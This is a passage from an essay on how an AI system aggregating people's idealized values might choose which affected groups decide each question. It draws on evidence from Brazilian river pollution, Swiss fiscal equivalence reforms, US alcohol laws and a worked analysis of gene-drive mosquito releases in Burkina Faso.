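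People already live under several governments of different sizes. Perry argues in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All Affected Principle* that the reasons for including people in a state also apply to local authorities and global bodies. But a new group for every choice would be unfamiliar, and a small number of lasting bases would avoid most of the instability that such constant change would cause.

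### Rules for a manageable number of bases

One way to limit the number of bases is to group choices that affect similar sets of people. *Federalism and Clubs* (1992) suggests that Europe may be moving towards "functional federalism", in which people belong to overlapping jurisdictions that each handle one class of public goods. Baleiras combines classes. He imagines eight goods, each with its own ideal size of government, and assigns them to three layers. Combining goods lets governments use the same staff and offices for several of them, and estimates of the ideal sizes are too rough to justify eight layers. The second reason applies strongly to an AI that has to estimate idealized values.

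To decide whether an existing base *S* is close enough for choice *c*, the AI can calculate the share of the total stakes that its members hold:

*K* = Σ *e*ᵢ(*c*) over members of *S* / Σ *e*ᵢ(*c*) over everyone.

Suppose a street's residents hold 100% of the stakes in a rule about music, 96% in street lighting and 60% in closing the street to traffic. If the AI requires a base to hold at least 95% of the stakes in a decision, the street's base can decide about music and lighting, while a base for the district decides about traffic. The residents should pay outsiders for any harm the lighting does them. The AI should also check that no outsider faces a severe loss, since the remaining 4% of the stakes in lighting could all belong to one person.

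If no existing base fits well and the AI decides by adding up members' stakes, it should choose a base that is slightly too large, because members with nothing at stake don't change the totals. If it counts votes or waits for agreement, those members might change the result, so it needs a base that fits more closely.

*Judge cumulative effects.* The AI should add up the losses that similar choices cause each person, whoever proposes them. The households' combined loss would then reach $1 with the second well, and they would join the base. If the AI also counted the wells it expected people to request later, the households would be in the base from the start. The AI should add up losses even when the choices don't interact, because each loss can still be small enough to fall below the cut-off.

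*A base that covers both groups should settle their conflicts.* In the valley, that base would include the farmers, the villagers, the other water users and the taxpayers. It only needs to keep the combined help above $50 an acre, so that farmers use the good land, and below $150, so that they leave the dry land idle. The original bases can make their own choices within those limits.

Almost every policy interacts slightly with many others, so joining bases for every interaction would soon bring in everyone. The AI should join them only when the interaction is large enough to change which options are best. The joint base would also have to decide who pays, because cheaper water and the subsidy bring the same total gain at different people's expense. If the water users and the taxpayers split the cost equally, at $50 an acre each, farmers would plant only the good land.

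## What happened where real jurisdictions did or did not match spillovers

The examples so far use invented towns and valleys, but economists have also studied real places where a border cuts across a river or the path of the wind, or where a government chose how much to leave to local governments. No government in these studies acted on idealized values, so the evidence is mostly about what a group does when it can ignore its neighbors.

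### Brazilian rivers as county borders moved

Between 1988 and 1996, the number of Brazilian municipalities rose from 4,124 to 5,507. According to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026), the rules for breaking away were lenient and federal subsidies were generous, until a constitutional amendment in 1996 effectively stopped new splits. The subsidies breached fiscal equivalence because taxpayers elsewhere helped pay for governments that served only the breakaway districts.

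Many of the new borders crossed rivers. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) used them to test whether a county (their word for a municipality) pollutes more when the people downstream live in another county. They followed the same monitoring stations from 1990 to 2007 and measured how pollution changed when a new border appeared nearby. Comparing rivers that cross many borders with rivers that cross few would be misleading, because places with small counties may also have more people or factories. They had 5,989 observations from 372 pairs of neighboring stations, and borders changed for 191 of the pairs.

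In their model, a county lets each riverside household consume, and therefore pollute, until a little more consumption would do as much harm downstream as it is worth to the household. The county counts harm only as far as its own border. Let the river have length 1, let *x* be a household's position on it, and let *b* be the point where the river leaves the county. If residents live evenly along the river, consumption *q* is worth ln *q*, and pollution fades steadily as the water flows, the county allows

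*q*(*x*) = 1 / (*c* + *h*), where *h* = 1 − *e*^−(*b* − *x*).

Here *c* is the cost of a unit of consumption and *h* is the harm that a unit does to the county's own residents downstream.

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and one county covers the whole river. For a household just upstream of the midpoint, at 0.49, *h* is 0.40 and the county allows 2.0 units. If the county splits at the midpoint, the upstream county counts harm of only 0.01 and allows the same household 9.1 units. The split raises the limit for a household at the river's source only from 1.4 to 2.0, because most of the people its pollution hurts still live in its county. Pollution should therefore climb as a river approaches the border where it leaves a county, climb more slowly on the other side, and be higher overall when the river crosses more borders.

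The data broadly fit this pattern. Lipscomb and Mobarak measured biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with sewage and other organic waste. In their main estimate, it rose by 2.1% for each kilometer closer to the exit border and by 3% to 4% for each additional border between two stations. A typical split adds one border and cuts the distance to the exit border from 6 km to 3 km. Together, these changes raise pollution by about 9%, or from 3.5 to 3.9 milligrams per liter at an average station. Water above 4 milligrams per liter is generally too dirty for recreation.

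The main worry is that counties split where pollution was about to get worse anyway. To check, Lipscomb and Mobarak reran the analysis as if each split had happened earlier than it did, and found no significant effect. This check is stronger for the rise near the border than for the number of borders, because each imaginary border still came with about 2% more pollution, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the real effect. Controlling for a county's decision to split raised the estimate for real borders to about 5% each, but left the rise per kilometer statistically insignificant. They also looked at pollution from soil erosion, which county officials can't easily steer towards a border, and found no systematic border pattern.

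Counties probably polluted their neighbors by being a little less careful where rivers would carry the waste away, not by setting out to dump it on them. Of the 2,121 counties that reported water pollution in a 2002 census, 1,595 named household sewage as a cause. Counties influence where people can build settlements without sewers and how strictly officials enforce the rules. Satellite images show that after a county split, night lights grew slightly more along the river just upstream of the new border where it left the county.

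These counties also shared a state government and had to meet federal minimum standards. We could therefore expect similar spillovers from an AI that gave each group its own base and relied on a few general limits to protect outsiders.

It's less clear that a base of idealized people would behave like a Brazilian county. Suppose the upstream county gave people across the border half the weight it gave its own residents. The household at 0.49 would then get 3.3 units instead of 9.1, which would remove about four-fifths of the increase from 2.0. When Lipscomb and Mobarak simulated the same half weight, the break at the border was no longer readily apparent. Idealized values might repair much of the damage from a base that is too narrow if idealization made people care that much about their neighbors, but we can't learn from the Brazilian data whether it would.

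Brazil responded by setting up river basin committees, in which officials from every level of government, water users and civic groups negotiate over the whole river. Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate that pollution rose by 2.1% per kilometer towards the border without a committee and by 0.3% with one. That difference is consistent with the idea that sizing the group to the spillover helps, but it isn't statistically significant, and only 339 observations came from places with a committee. Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result suggestive. They also write that the rise disappears where neighboring mayors belong to the same party, although the difference in their table is tiny.

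If the committees do work, they are an encouraging model for an AI. They cover the river without merging the counties, so each county can still run its own schools and streets. But their members bargain, so a downstream county may have to offer something in return for cleaner water, whereas an AI could count the harm to that county directly.

### Pollution across other borders

Earlier research on rivers reached similar conclusions with weaker designs. *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers* (Sigman 2001) compared pollution at monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers. Free riding seemed to raise pollution substantially in rivers shared by several countries. But some of those countries may pollute more everywhere, and the estimates were sensitive to whether the analysis allowed for such lasting differences between countries.

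Sigman's later study of the United States, which Lipscomb and Mobarak summarize, followed individual stations over time. Water quality downstream of a state fell by 4% after the state took over environmental authority from the federal government, at a cost of about $17 million a year. The rivers and state borders stayed the same, and only the level of government in charge changed. However, researchers can't use a fixed border to measure how pollution varies with distance from it. The Brazilian study added that measurement.

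*Decentralization and Environmental Quality* (Sigman 2007) extended the comparison to many countries. An early version linked decentralization to higher levels of a pollutant that travels across a region, but not of one whose effects stay local. This is what we would expect if local governments look after their own residents and neglect people elsewhere. A later revision reported that pollution also varied more between jurisdictions in federal countries. This could mean that local governments fitted their policies to local wishes, as Oates hoped, or that some did a bad job. Pollution readings alone don't distinguish the two, so an AI shouldn't take variety between bases as proof that each is getting what it wants.

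Air is even harder to contain than water. *Downwind and out* (2021) used a model of how particles move in the wind to trace nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide from American coal plants. It estimates that within six hours of release, most of the emissions have left the state they came from and 99% have left the county. It also argues that the plants were sited strategically, with jurisdictions taking advantage of the wind.

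A county is clearly a poor unit for decisions about a coal plant's chimney, but the share of smoke that leaves the county is not a measure of how much of the harm occurs outside it. If the plant stands beside a city and the wind carries its smoke over an empty desert, the 1% that stays in the county might do much of the damage. If the plant stands in the desert upwind of the city, nearly all the damage may occur outside the county. An AI would need to know who breathes the smoke, and how much they mind, before it could determine whose values should guide the decision.

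In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec studied what happens when many local governments share the same air. They used natural terrain to predict how many local governments each American metropolitan area has, because areas with more governments could also differ in other ways. Areas with more governments had significantly worse air and more of the toxic pollutants most closely tied to cancer. The additional pollution lowered house values by at least 3%.

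This method works only if terrain affects air quality solely through the number of governments, which isn't obvious because hills can also trap smog. Local drinking water didn't follow the same pattern as air quality. That counts against the idea that areas with many governments are just badly run, but it doesn't rule out trapped smog as an explanation for the air quality results.

The house prices put a value on the harm, but they reflect what buyers know and can afford. An AI serving idealized values might find a larger loss, since better-informed people might pay more to avoid a cancer risk that most buyers have never heard of.

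### Why the cost of cutting pollution decides the comparison

The studies of rivers and air show what goes wrong when a group is too small, but not whether one policy for everyone would be better. Banzhaf and Chupp (2012), in *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities*, compared the errors of state policy and uniform national policy for US air pollution. States acting in their own interest can respond to local conditions but ignore the pollution they send to other states. A central government that sets one price on pollution counts all the harm, but charges the same for a ton that drifts over a city as for one that drifts over farmland.

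Banzhaf and Chupp simulated the electricity industry and found that one uniform price on pollution did much better than separate state policies. As in Besley and Coate's model, the result depends on the size of the spillovers and the differences between states. Banzhaf and Chupp add that it also depends on the shape of the marginal abatement cost curve, where marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more ton of pollution.

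Suppose a ton of pollution does $40 of harm when it comes from a plant in one state and $120 when it comes from a plant in another. In both cases a quarter of the harm falls outside the state. If each state charges plants only for the harm to its own residents, the charges are $30 and $90. A central government would charge $80 in both. Plants make every cut that costs less than the charge, and the table gives two possibilities for how many tons each state's plants can cut at each cost:

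| Cost of cutting a ton | Tons if costs rise steadily | Tons if most cuts are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 10 | 80 |
| $65 | 10 | 10 |
| $95 | 10 | 2 |

With state charges, plants in the low-harm state skip cuts that cost $35 a ton and are worth $40, a loss of $5 a ton. Plants in the high-harm state skip cuts that cost $95 a ton and are worth $120, a loss of $25 a ton. With the uniform charge, plants in the low-harm state make cuts that cost $65 a ton but are worth only $40, which wastes $25 a ton, while plants in the high-harm state still skip the $95 cuts.

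If costs rise steadily, the total loss is $300 under the state charges and $500 under the uniform charge, so the states should decide. If most cuts are cheap, the loss is $450 under the state charges and only $300 under the uniform charge. The harm, spillovers and charges are the same in both cases. The result changes because the low-harm state's charge is slightly too small to bring about many cheap cuts.

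More generally, if *H* is the harm from a ton, *p* is the charge, and *r* is the number of additional tons that plants cut for each extra dollar of charge, the loss from a wrong charge is roughly

½ × (*H* − *p*)² × *r*.

When marginal costs are convex, meaning they start out nearly flat and then rise more and more steeply, *r* is large at low charges and small at high ones. A state that ignores outsiders sets its charge too low, where plants respond most. The uniform charge can be too high or too low, but its errors tend to fall where plants respond less. Convex costs therefore increase the loss from local policies, as the working paper version, *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, explains.

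An AI choosing a base should therefore ask how much a group could help outsiders with little effort or sacrifice. Suppose a street's residents could spare the next street most of their noise by turning their loudspeakers around. Even if the spillover were modest, an AI whose base included only the first street would have no reason to favor this small effort. If the only remedy were to rebuild every house, leaving the neighbors out of the base would change little, because an AI whose base included them would probably still leave the houses alone.

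The comparison between states and a central government carries over less well. According to VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, the ideal policy of charging each source for exactly the harm it does is unobtainable in practice. An AI might come close. In the example, it could charge $40 in one state and $120 in the other, and lose nothing. The simulation also assumes that states care only about their own residents, and its states differ in how much harm a ton of pollution does, not in what people value. It is evidence about air pollution under two imperfect policies, so it gives no general reason to prefer a wide base for matters such as library hours.

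### Alcohol laws and local control

Oates's argument for local choice depends on people in different places wanting different things. If governments follow his advice, we should see more local control where tastes vary more. In *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002) used American alcohol laws for what they describe as the first formal test of this prediction.

When national prohibition ended in 1933, each state had to decide how to control alcohol, and about half let counties or towns decide. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee studied the choices states made from 1934 to 1970 and found that states with more varied preferences were more likely to hand over control.

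The result supports the idea that a large group will sometimes choose to let smaller ones decide. In each of these states, a legislature representing everyone gave up its own power over alcohol, much as a wide base might adopt a rule that creates narrow ones. But the test examined what states did, not whether people were better off afterwards. Even when opinion in a state varies, local choice adds little if every county is divided in the same way, as with the streets of early risers and night owls.

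In *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era* (2023, published in a journal in 2026), Arnold and Sieg study how much local control was worth in the largest state that decentralized. They used records of 102 votes on alcohol in the Texas legislature between 1931 and 1937 to estimate what legislators wanted, then built a model of the choice between state and local control. They found significant spillovers, but the model still predicts notable gains from decentralization.

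In contrast to the pollution studies, the Texas result suggests that a border can be worth having despite spillovers if people on its two sides want very different things. This fits the critical level of spillover in Besley and Coate's model. However, the gains are a model's prediction, and legislative votes are an indirect guide to what residents wanted.

Voting records are an even more indirect guide to idealized values. Some voters in the 1930s opposed alcohol because they feared violence and poverty at home, while others disapproved of drinking as such. With better information, the first group might have preferred treatment or policing to a ban. The second group's disapproval of drinkers in other counties would be a moral spillover, and the value of local control depends partly on whether that disapproval counts. An AI choosing bases for such a matter would have to separate these motives,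 which it couldn't do from voting records alone.

### Fiscal equivalence in the Swiss constitution

Switzerland wrote fiscal equivalence into its constitution. Under Article 43a, the community that benefits from a public service must pay for it, and the community that pays may decide on it. Together, these rules make the people who benefit, pay and decide the same people, as Olson's principle requires. The article also follows subsidiarity, the preference for the lower level of government, by limiting the federal government to tasks that the cantons, Switzerland's 26 member states, can't perform or that need uniform rules. It also requires governments to make basic services available to everyone in a comparable way, which limits how far the cantons can differ.

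Voters approved the article in 2004 as part of a larger reform of federal and cantonal finances, which took effect in 2008. According to *Entflechtung 27* (2026), a press release from the federal finance administration (EFV), the reform separated federal from cantonal tasks in 17 areas. It also introduced a new system of equalization payments. The constitution now lets the federal government, at the request of interested cantons, require others to join agreements on matters such as wastewater, urban transport and universities. A canton whose residents use a neighbor's university may therefore have to help pay for it, while both cantons keep their other powers.

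Switzerland's record shows how hard fiscal equivalence is to maintain, but it can't show how much good the principle did, because no one can observe what Switzerland would have been like without the article. EFV acknowledges that federal and cantonal tasks and funding have become more entangled again in a growing number of areas. Responsibilities are partly unclear, and the two levels shift burdens onto each other. In a separate document on budget savings, the Swiss finance ministry, EFD, reports that about 30% of federal spending goes to the cantons, which suggests how closely the two budgets are connected. Not all of this is a problem, since equalization payments are meant to help poorer cantons.

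The entanglement arises partly because the cantons carry out much of federal law. The federal parliament can therefore decide on a benefit that the cantons have to administer and partly pay for. For example, supplementary benefits top up old-age and disability pensions that don't cover basic living costs. The federal government sets the rules for the part that covers subsistence and pays five-eighths of its cost, while the cantons pay the rest. If parliament raised spending on that part by 80 million francs, the cantons would have to pay 30 million of the increase.

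According to EFV's overview of the proposals, one option now under discussion would have the federal government pay the whole cost of subsistence. The federal government would keep its power over the rules, and the cantons would keep administering the benefits and paying recipients' illness and disability costs. An overall settlement would balance the money that moves between the two levels, so the cantons wouldn't simply save the three-eighths they now pay.

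The compensation cancels out the savings from moving the cost of existing benefits, but the new division would also apply to later increases. As long as the compensation didn't grow with each increase, parliament would face the full 80 million francs the next time it wanted to raise benefits. An AI dividing its time among groups could similarly give each group an allowance that left it no worse off than before, then count the full time of any further request against that group.

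### The Swiss review in 2026

The option on supplementary benefits comes from Entflechtung 27 ("disentanglement 27"), a joint review by the federal government and the cantons. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped an earlier attempt in 2021, and the two sides began again in June 2024 with a list of 21 areas, according to *Projekt zur Aufgabenteilung zwischen Bund und Kantonen* in Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics. Their interim report, published on April 24, 2026, proposes a closer look at 14 of the areas, including parts of security, social policy, transport and education. The two sides are due to decide on the next steps by the end of 2026, and the final report should follow at the end of 2027.

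Responses to the interim report were divided. *Entflechtung 27* (2026), from the main Swiss business federation, economiesuisse, calls the results unsatisfactory and argues for more than a minimal consensus. It points out that the Swiss system isn't supposed to have any truly joint tasks. SAB represents mountain and rural regions, and its members include 22 cantons and about 600 municipalities. Its *Stellungnahme zum Zwischenbericht Entflechtung 27* (2026) lists the costs that the options would shift, most of them onto the cantons.

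Those costs shouldn't leave the cantons worse off, because the review is supposed to be budget-neutral, with money moving along with the tasks. But a settlement that balances today may not balance in 20 years if the cantons take on the services whose costs grow fastest. Suppose a canton takes over a service that costs 100 million francs a year and receives the same amount each year to fund it. If the cost grows by 3% a year and the payment stays fixed, the canton will be short by about 81 million francs a year after 20 years. Fiscal equivalence may require the canton to bear that increase if its residents benefit from the service and it can control the cost, but it has little control over a cost that grows only because people are living longer.

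The Swiss experience suggests reviewing an AI's assignment of bases regularly, even if the original assignment was right. Each new shared program may have seemed sensible by itself, and the entanglement became a serious problem only as these programs accumulated. It is hard to undo partly for reasons specific to governments. The two levels of government are reviewing their own division of tasks, and both have budgets and powers to protect, so neither is likely to accept a large loss. A base has no budget office or career officials, so an AI could redraw it without threatening anyone's job. But the AI's developer and paying users would still have interests to protect, and a company that had to pay for what a base decided would have as much reason as a finance ministry to dispute the base's boundaries.

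## The steps applied to a release of genetically modified mosquitoes

Researchers hope to reduce malaria by releasing genetically modified mosquitoes. Some die out within weeks near the village where they are released, while others could spread a new trait across several countries. An AI choosing whose idealized values to follow would have to treat the two kinds differently.

### Malaria and gene drives

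Mosquitoes spread the parasite that causes malaria. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* cites World Health Organization estimates of 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of the burden in Africa. Children under five account for about three-quarters of the deaths there.

Burkina Faso, in West Africa, has about 23.5 million people. The WHO estimated that it had 8.1 million malaria cases and 16,146 malaria deaths in 2023, according to Target Malaria (2025), a research consortium that develops modified mosquitoes. For 2025, allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) put reported cases at about 7.3 million, down 32% from the year before, and reported deaths at just under 2,000. Reported deaths are far below the WHO's estimates, probably because many people die without a clinic recording the cause.

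A mosquito normally passes a modified gene to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share by copying itself. According to *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation*, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at the same spot, and the cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If each carrier leaves two surviving offspring and 97.5% of them inherit the drive, one carrier becomes about 800 in ten generations, whereas an ordinary gene would still have only one carrier on average.

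A drive can therefore spread even if it harms mosquitoes. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) used a drive that makes females with two copies sterile. It wiped out caged populations within 12 generations. Other drives would leave mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit malaria.

Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria hopes for field trials by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026), and Nation's *'Gene drive mosquitoes’ set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reports that scientists in Tanzania plan a release by 2029.

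### Who has decided so far

Target Malaria had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012, starting with strains without a gene drive. In 2019, it released sterile males in the village of Bana. In July 2025, the national biosafety and environmental agencies authorized the release of a second strain, which produces mostly male offspring. An ethics committee also approved the release, and Target Malaria says the villages at its field sites agreed.

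The team made one small release on August 11. A week later, the authorities told it to suspend its work, and on August 22 the research ministry announced that the whole project in Burkina Faso had ended. According to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, the authorities sealed the facilities and planned to destroy the remaining samples. By August 2026, Think Global Health described the consortium as continuing in Uganda, with no releases planned, and mentioned no restart in Burkina Faso.

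The halt is weak evidence of what people in Burkina Faso wanted. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) called Target Malaria the latest organization to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. The villages' agreement is also disputed. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which opposes the project, alleged that Target Malaria had used intimidation and false promises and had divided communities. An AI would have to investigate these claims, and it shouldn't dismiss them as moral spillovers, because they concern harm to the villagers themselves.

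### The footprint of each release

Yao, Millogo and colleagues (2022), in *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*, describe the release of 14,850 marked males, some sterile and some their unmodified brothers. The researchers caught no sterile male more than 497 meters from the release point and none after day 11. None of the roughly 1,090 mosquitoes they tested over seven months of monitoring carried the modification. They recaptured only 3.6% of the marked males, so some may have flown farther. One unmodified brother reached 1.7 kilometers, so 2 kilometers is a reasonable limit for the footprint. The strain released in 2025 would need a somewhat larger limit, because its offspring can carry the trait for several generations.

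A gene drive could reach much farther. North, Burt and Godfray (2020), in *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive*, simulated a million square kilometers centered on Burkina Faso, including parts of Mali, Niger, Benin and Ghana. Releasing 5,000 males a year in each of 434 settlements, 1% of all settlements in the area, reduced the number of biting females by about 95% within four years. That result assumes an ideal drive and no resistance that restores fertility. With the side effects that Kyrou and colleagues measured, the reduction was 64% to 69% after eight years.

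*Modelling the potential of genetic control of malaria mosquitoes at national scale* (North, Burt and Godfray, 2019) compared an earlier model of a different drive with sterile males. In the model, the drive reached 98.7% of settlements within four years. Releasing 50,000 sterile males in every settlement once a year reduced mosquito numbers by only 0.4%.

Both models spread the releases over the whole region, so they don't show how far a drive would travel from Burkina Faso alone. That may depend mainly on the wind. *Spatial modelling for population replacement of mosquito vectors at continental scale* (Beeton, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated releases on five African islands. When the wind carried mosquitoes for nine hours a night, the drive reached the mainland from four of the islands. When it carried them for two hours, the drive reached the mainland from two, and without wind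 the drive didn't spread noticeably on a continental scale. The simulated drive did its carriers almost no harm, so a drive that reduces mosquito numbers might not spread as well.

We can measure people's stakes in healthy days, assuming that a death takes away 20,000 and a case of malaria takes away five. By the WHO's estimates, the average person in Burkina Faso then loses about 15.5 healthy days a year to malaria. *The potential of gene drives in malaria vector species to control malaria* (Hancock, North and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a drive in two closely related mosquito species would prevent 19% of young children's cases in western Burkina Faso over 12 years, with a range from almost nothing to 41%. If the same percentage applied to everyone, and to deaths as well as cases, the average person would gain 2.9 healthy days a year.

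However, Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* reports an ecologist's worry that losing mosquitoes could harm their predators and disrupt ecosystems. Suppose there is a 1% chance of damage that would make everyone in the region lose 50 healthy days a year. The expected loss is half a day per person a year, which leaves a net gain of 2.4 days.

The table shows the footprint of each release, assuming that the whole modeled region is as densely populated as Burkina Faso and would benefit equally, that one person in six is under five, and that the main effect of releasing sterile males is the inconvenience of hosting researchers. The number of objectors and how strongly they object are also assumptions.

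| Group | People | Sterile males, days a year each | Drive, days a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 km of the release | 1,500 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Rest of Burkina Faso | 23.5 million | 0 | +2.4 |
| Neighboring countries in the region | 62 million | 0 | +2.4 |
| Children born after the decision, until age five | More each year | 0 | +11.6 |
| Distant people who object on moral grounds | 500 million | 0 | −1, if this counts |

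Future people matter sooner here than with nuclear waste. Five years after the decision, every child under five will have been born since it was made, so about three-quarters of the lives a gene drive saved from then on would be those of people who didn't exist when the AI chose. A base of living people excludes them but includes most of their future parents, who would presumably care a great deal about them.

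### Cutoffs, weights and payments

Suppose the AI admits anyone with at least one healthy day a year at stake. Under the WHO's estimates, the base for the drive would include all 86 million people in the region. If the AI used Burkina Faso's reported figures for 2025 instead, the average gain would fall to about 0.6 days, or 0.1 after subtracting the ecological risk. The AI would then exclude most people from the base because of how officials count deaths.

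Stake weights avoid this jump. The total direct gain is about 206 million days a year under the WHO's estimates and about 10 million under the reported figures, so both favor the drive. But the result would reverse if the chance of ecological damage were above 5.9% under the WHO's estimates, or above only about 1.2% under the reported figures.

For the sterile males, the same cutoff would leave nobody in the base, so the project could use the village without asking anyone there. With stake weights, the 1,500 people nearby hold all the direct stakes. Together they would lose 150 days a year, so if they considered only themselves, they would refuse unless the project paid them. The main benefit is knowledge that could help people elsewhere, so it makes sense for outsiders to pay.

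Outsiders already pay for the research. The Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker, provide Target Malaria's core funding. The people a gene drive would protect might therefore accept it even if the money could do more good elsewhere. An AI could correct for this by including bed nets and vaccines of equal cost among the options, if the funders allowed it.

### A village, a country or a region

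One village can accept sterile males while the next refuses them, so the AI can tailor the outcome to each village. The base for each release can be the people within about 2 kilometers of it.

A gene drive, like the dam, gives everyone in range the same outcome, so if only Burkina Faso or only Ghana wanted it, separate bases couldn't satisfy both countries. Burkina Faso's residents would hold about 27% of the direct stakes in the modeled region, far below the 95% suggested earlier as a test of whether a base fits. The base should therefore include at least everyone in the region.

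The base might need to be larger still. Suppose another 350 million people live elsewhere in West Africa and would have the same stake if the drive reached them. If the chance of that were 50%, the original region would hold only a third of the expected stakes. It would hold 95% only if the chance were below about 1.3%. Beeton and colleagues' results don't justify that much confidence, so a base of all West Africa seems safer until researchers know more about how mosquitoes travel on the wind.

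Releasing a drive on an island could make the decision more local, because if the drive stayed there, the country that chose it would be the only one affected. Campos, Rašić and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of Gene Flow in Anopheles coluzzii Populations*, studied mosquitoes on São Tomé and Príncipe to help assess whether the islands would suit a field trial. But a drive could spread from an island close to the mainland. In Beeton and colleagues' model, a drive released on Bioko, an island of Equatorial Guinea 32 kilometers offshore, reached the mainland with nine hours of wind a night but not with two.

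Existing institutions are a poor match for the areas these releases would affect. In Burkina Faso, a national ministry overrode villages' reported agreement to a release that would probably have affected only people nearby. For a gene-drive release, the same ministry would represent too few of the people affected. Malaria Consortium's *Critical conversations on genetic control strategies for malaria control in East Africa* warns that East Africa has no regional framework for modified mosquitoes that cross borders, and that this could lead to diplomatic disputes.

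### Trials that lead to a drive

The ministry's intervention makes more sense if the small releases are steps towards a gene drive. The villagers lose 150 days a year to the sterile release, which by itself prevents almost no malaria. But if its results raised the chance of a correct decision about the drive by one in 100,000, the improvement would be worth about 2,000 days a year.

An AI that judged each trial separately could therefore miss most of what was at stake, as it would with the 200 wells. Each harmless trial might make the next easier to approve, and a gene drive could be ready before people in neighboring countries had any say.

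It would be better for a lasting regional base to decide whether to pursue gene drives at all, which trials had to come first and what results would stop the program. Each village could then decide whether to host a trial. The regional base could also handle every later drive proposal, so the AI wouldn't need to create a new base for each strain. A village's consent to sterile males would not count as consent to a drive.

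### How much distant objections count

Some people far away may object to deliberately wiping out a wild population, even if its loss would never affect them. Better information might remove objections based on mistakes, such as the belief that a gene drive would eliminate all mosquitoes, when Target Malaria is targeting four of more than 3,500 species. But someone who thinks humans have no right to do this to any species may still think so after learning all the facts.

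In the table, 500 million objectors would each give up one healthy day a year to stop the drive. If the AI counts their objections fully, they outweigh the direct gain of 206 million days. The drive goes ahead if the AI gives their objections less than about 41% of the weight of direct effects, or less than 2% if it uses the reported malaria figures.

Neither fiscal equivalence nor the decentralization theorem determines that weight. Cederborg's filter doesn't either, because the objection isn't aimed at any person. If the AI counts objections from distant people, it should also count the wishes of distant people who want fewer children to die of malaria, and these might be stronger.

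Waiting for agreement would still involve a judgment. If the gene drive prevented 19% of malaria deaths, each year without it would mean about 3,100 more deaths in Burkina Faso by the WHO's estimates, or about 380 by the reported figures. But a drive would be hard to recall once it had spread, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence for releasing one than for releasing sterile males.

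The street's noise rule raises few of these difficulties, because its effects are local and easy to reverse. Either a reasonable cutoff or stake weights would give the decision mainly to the same 200 people. Strangers might disapprove of late music, but leaving them out would be much less controversial than ignoring people who object to eliminating a wild population.
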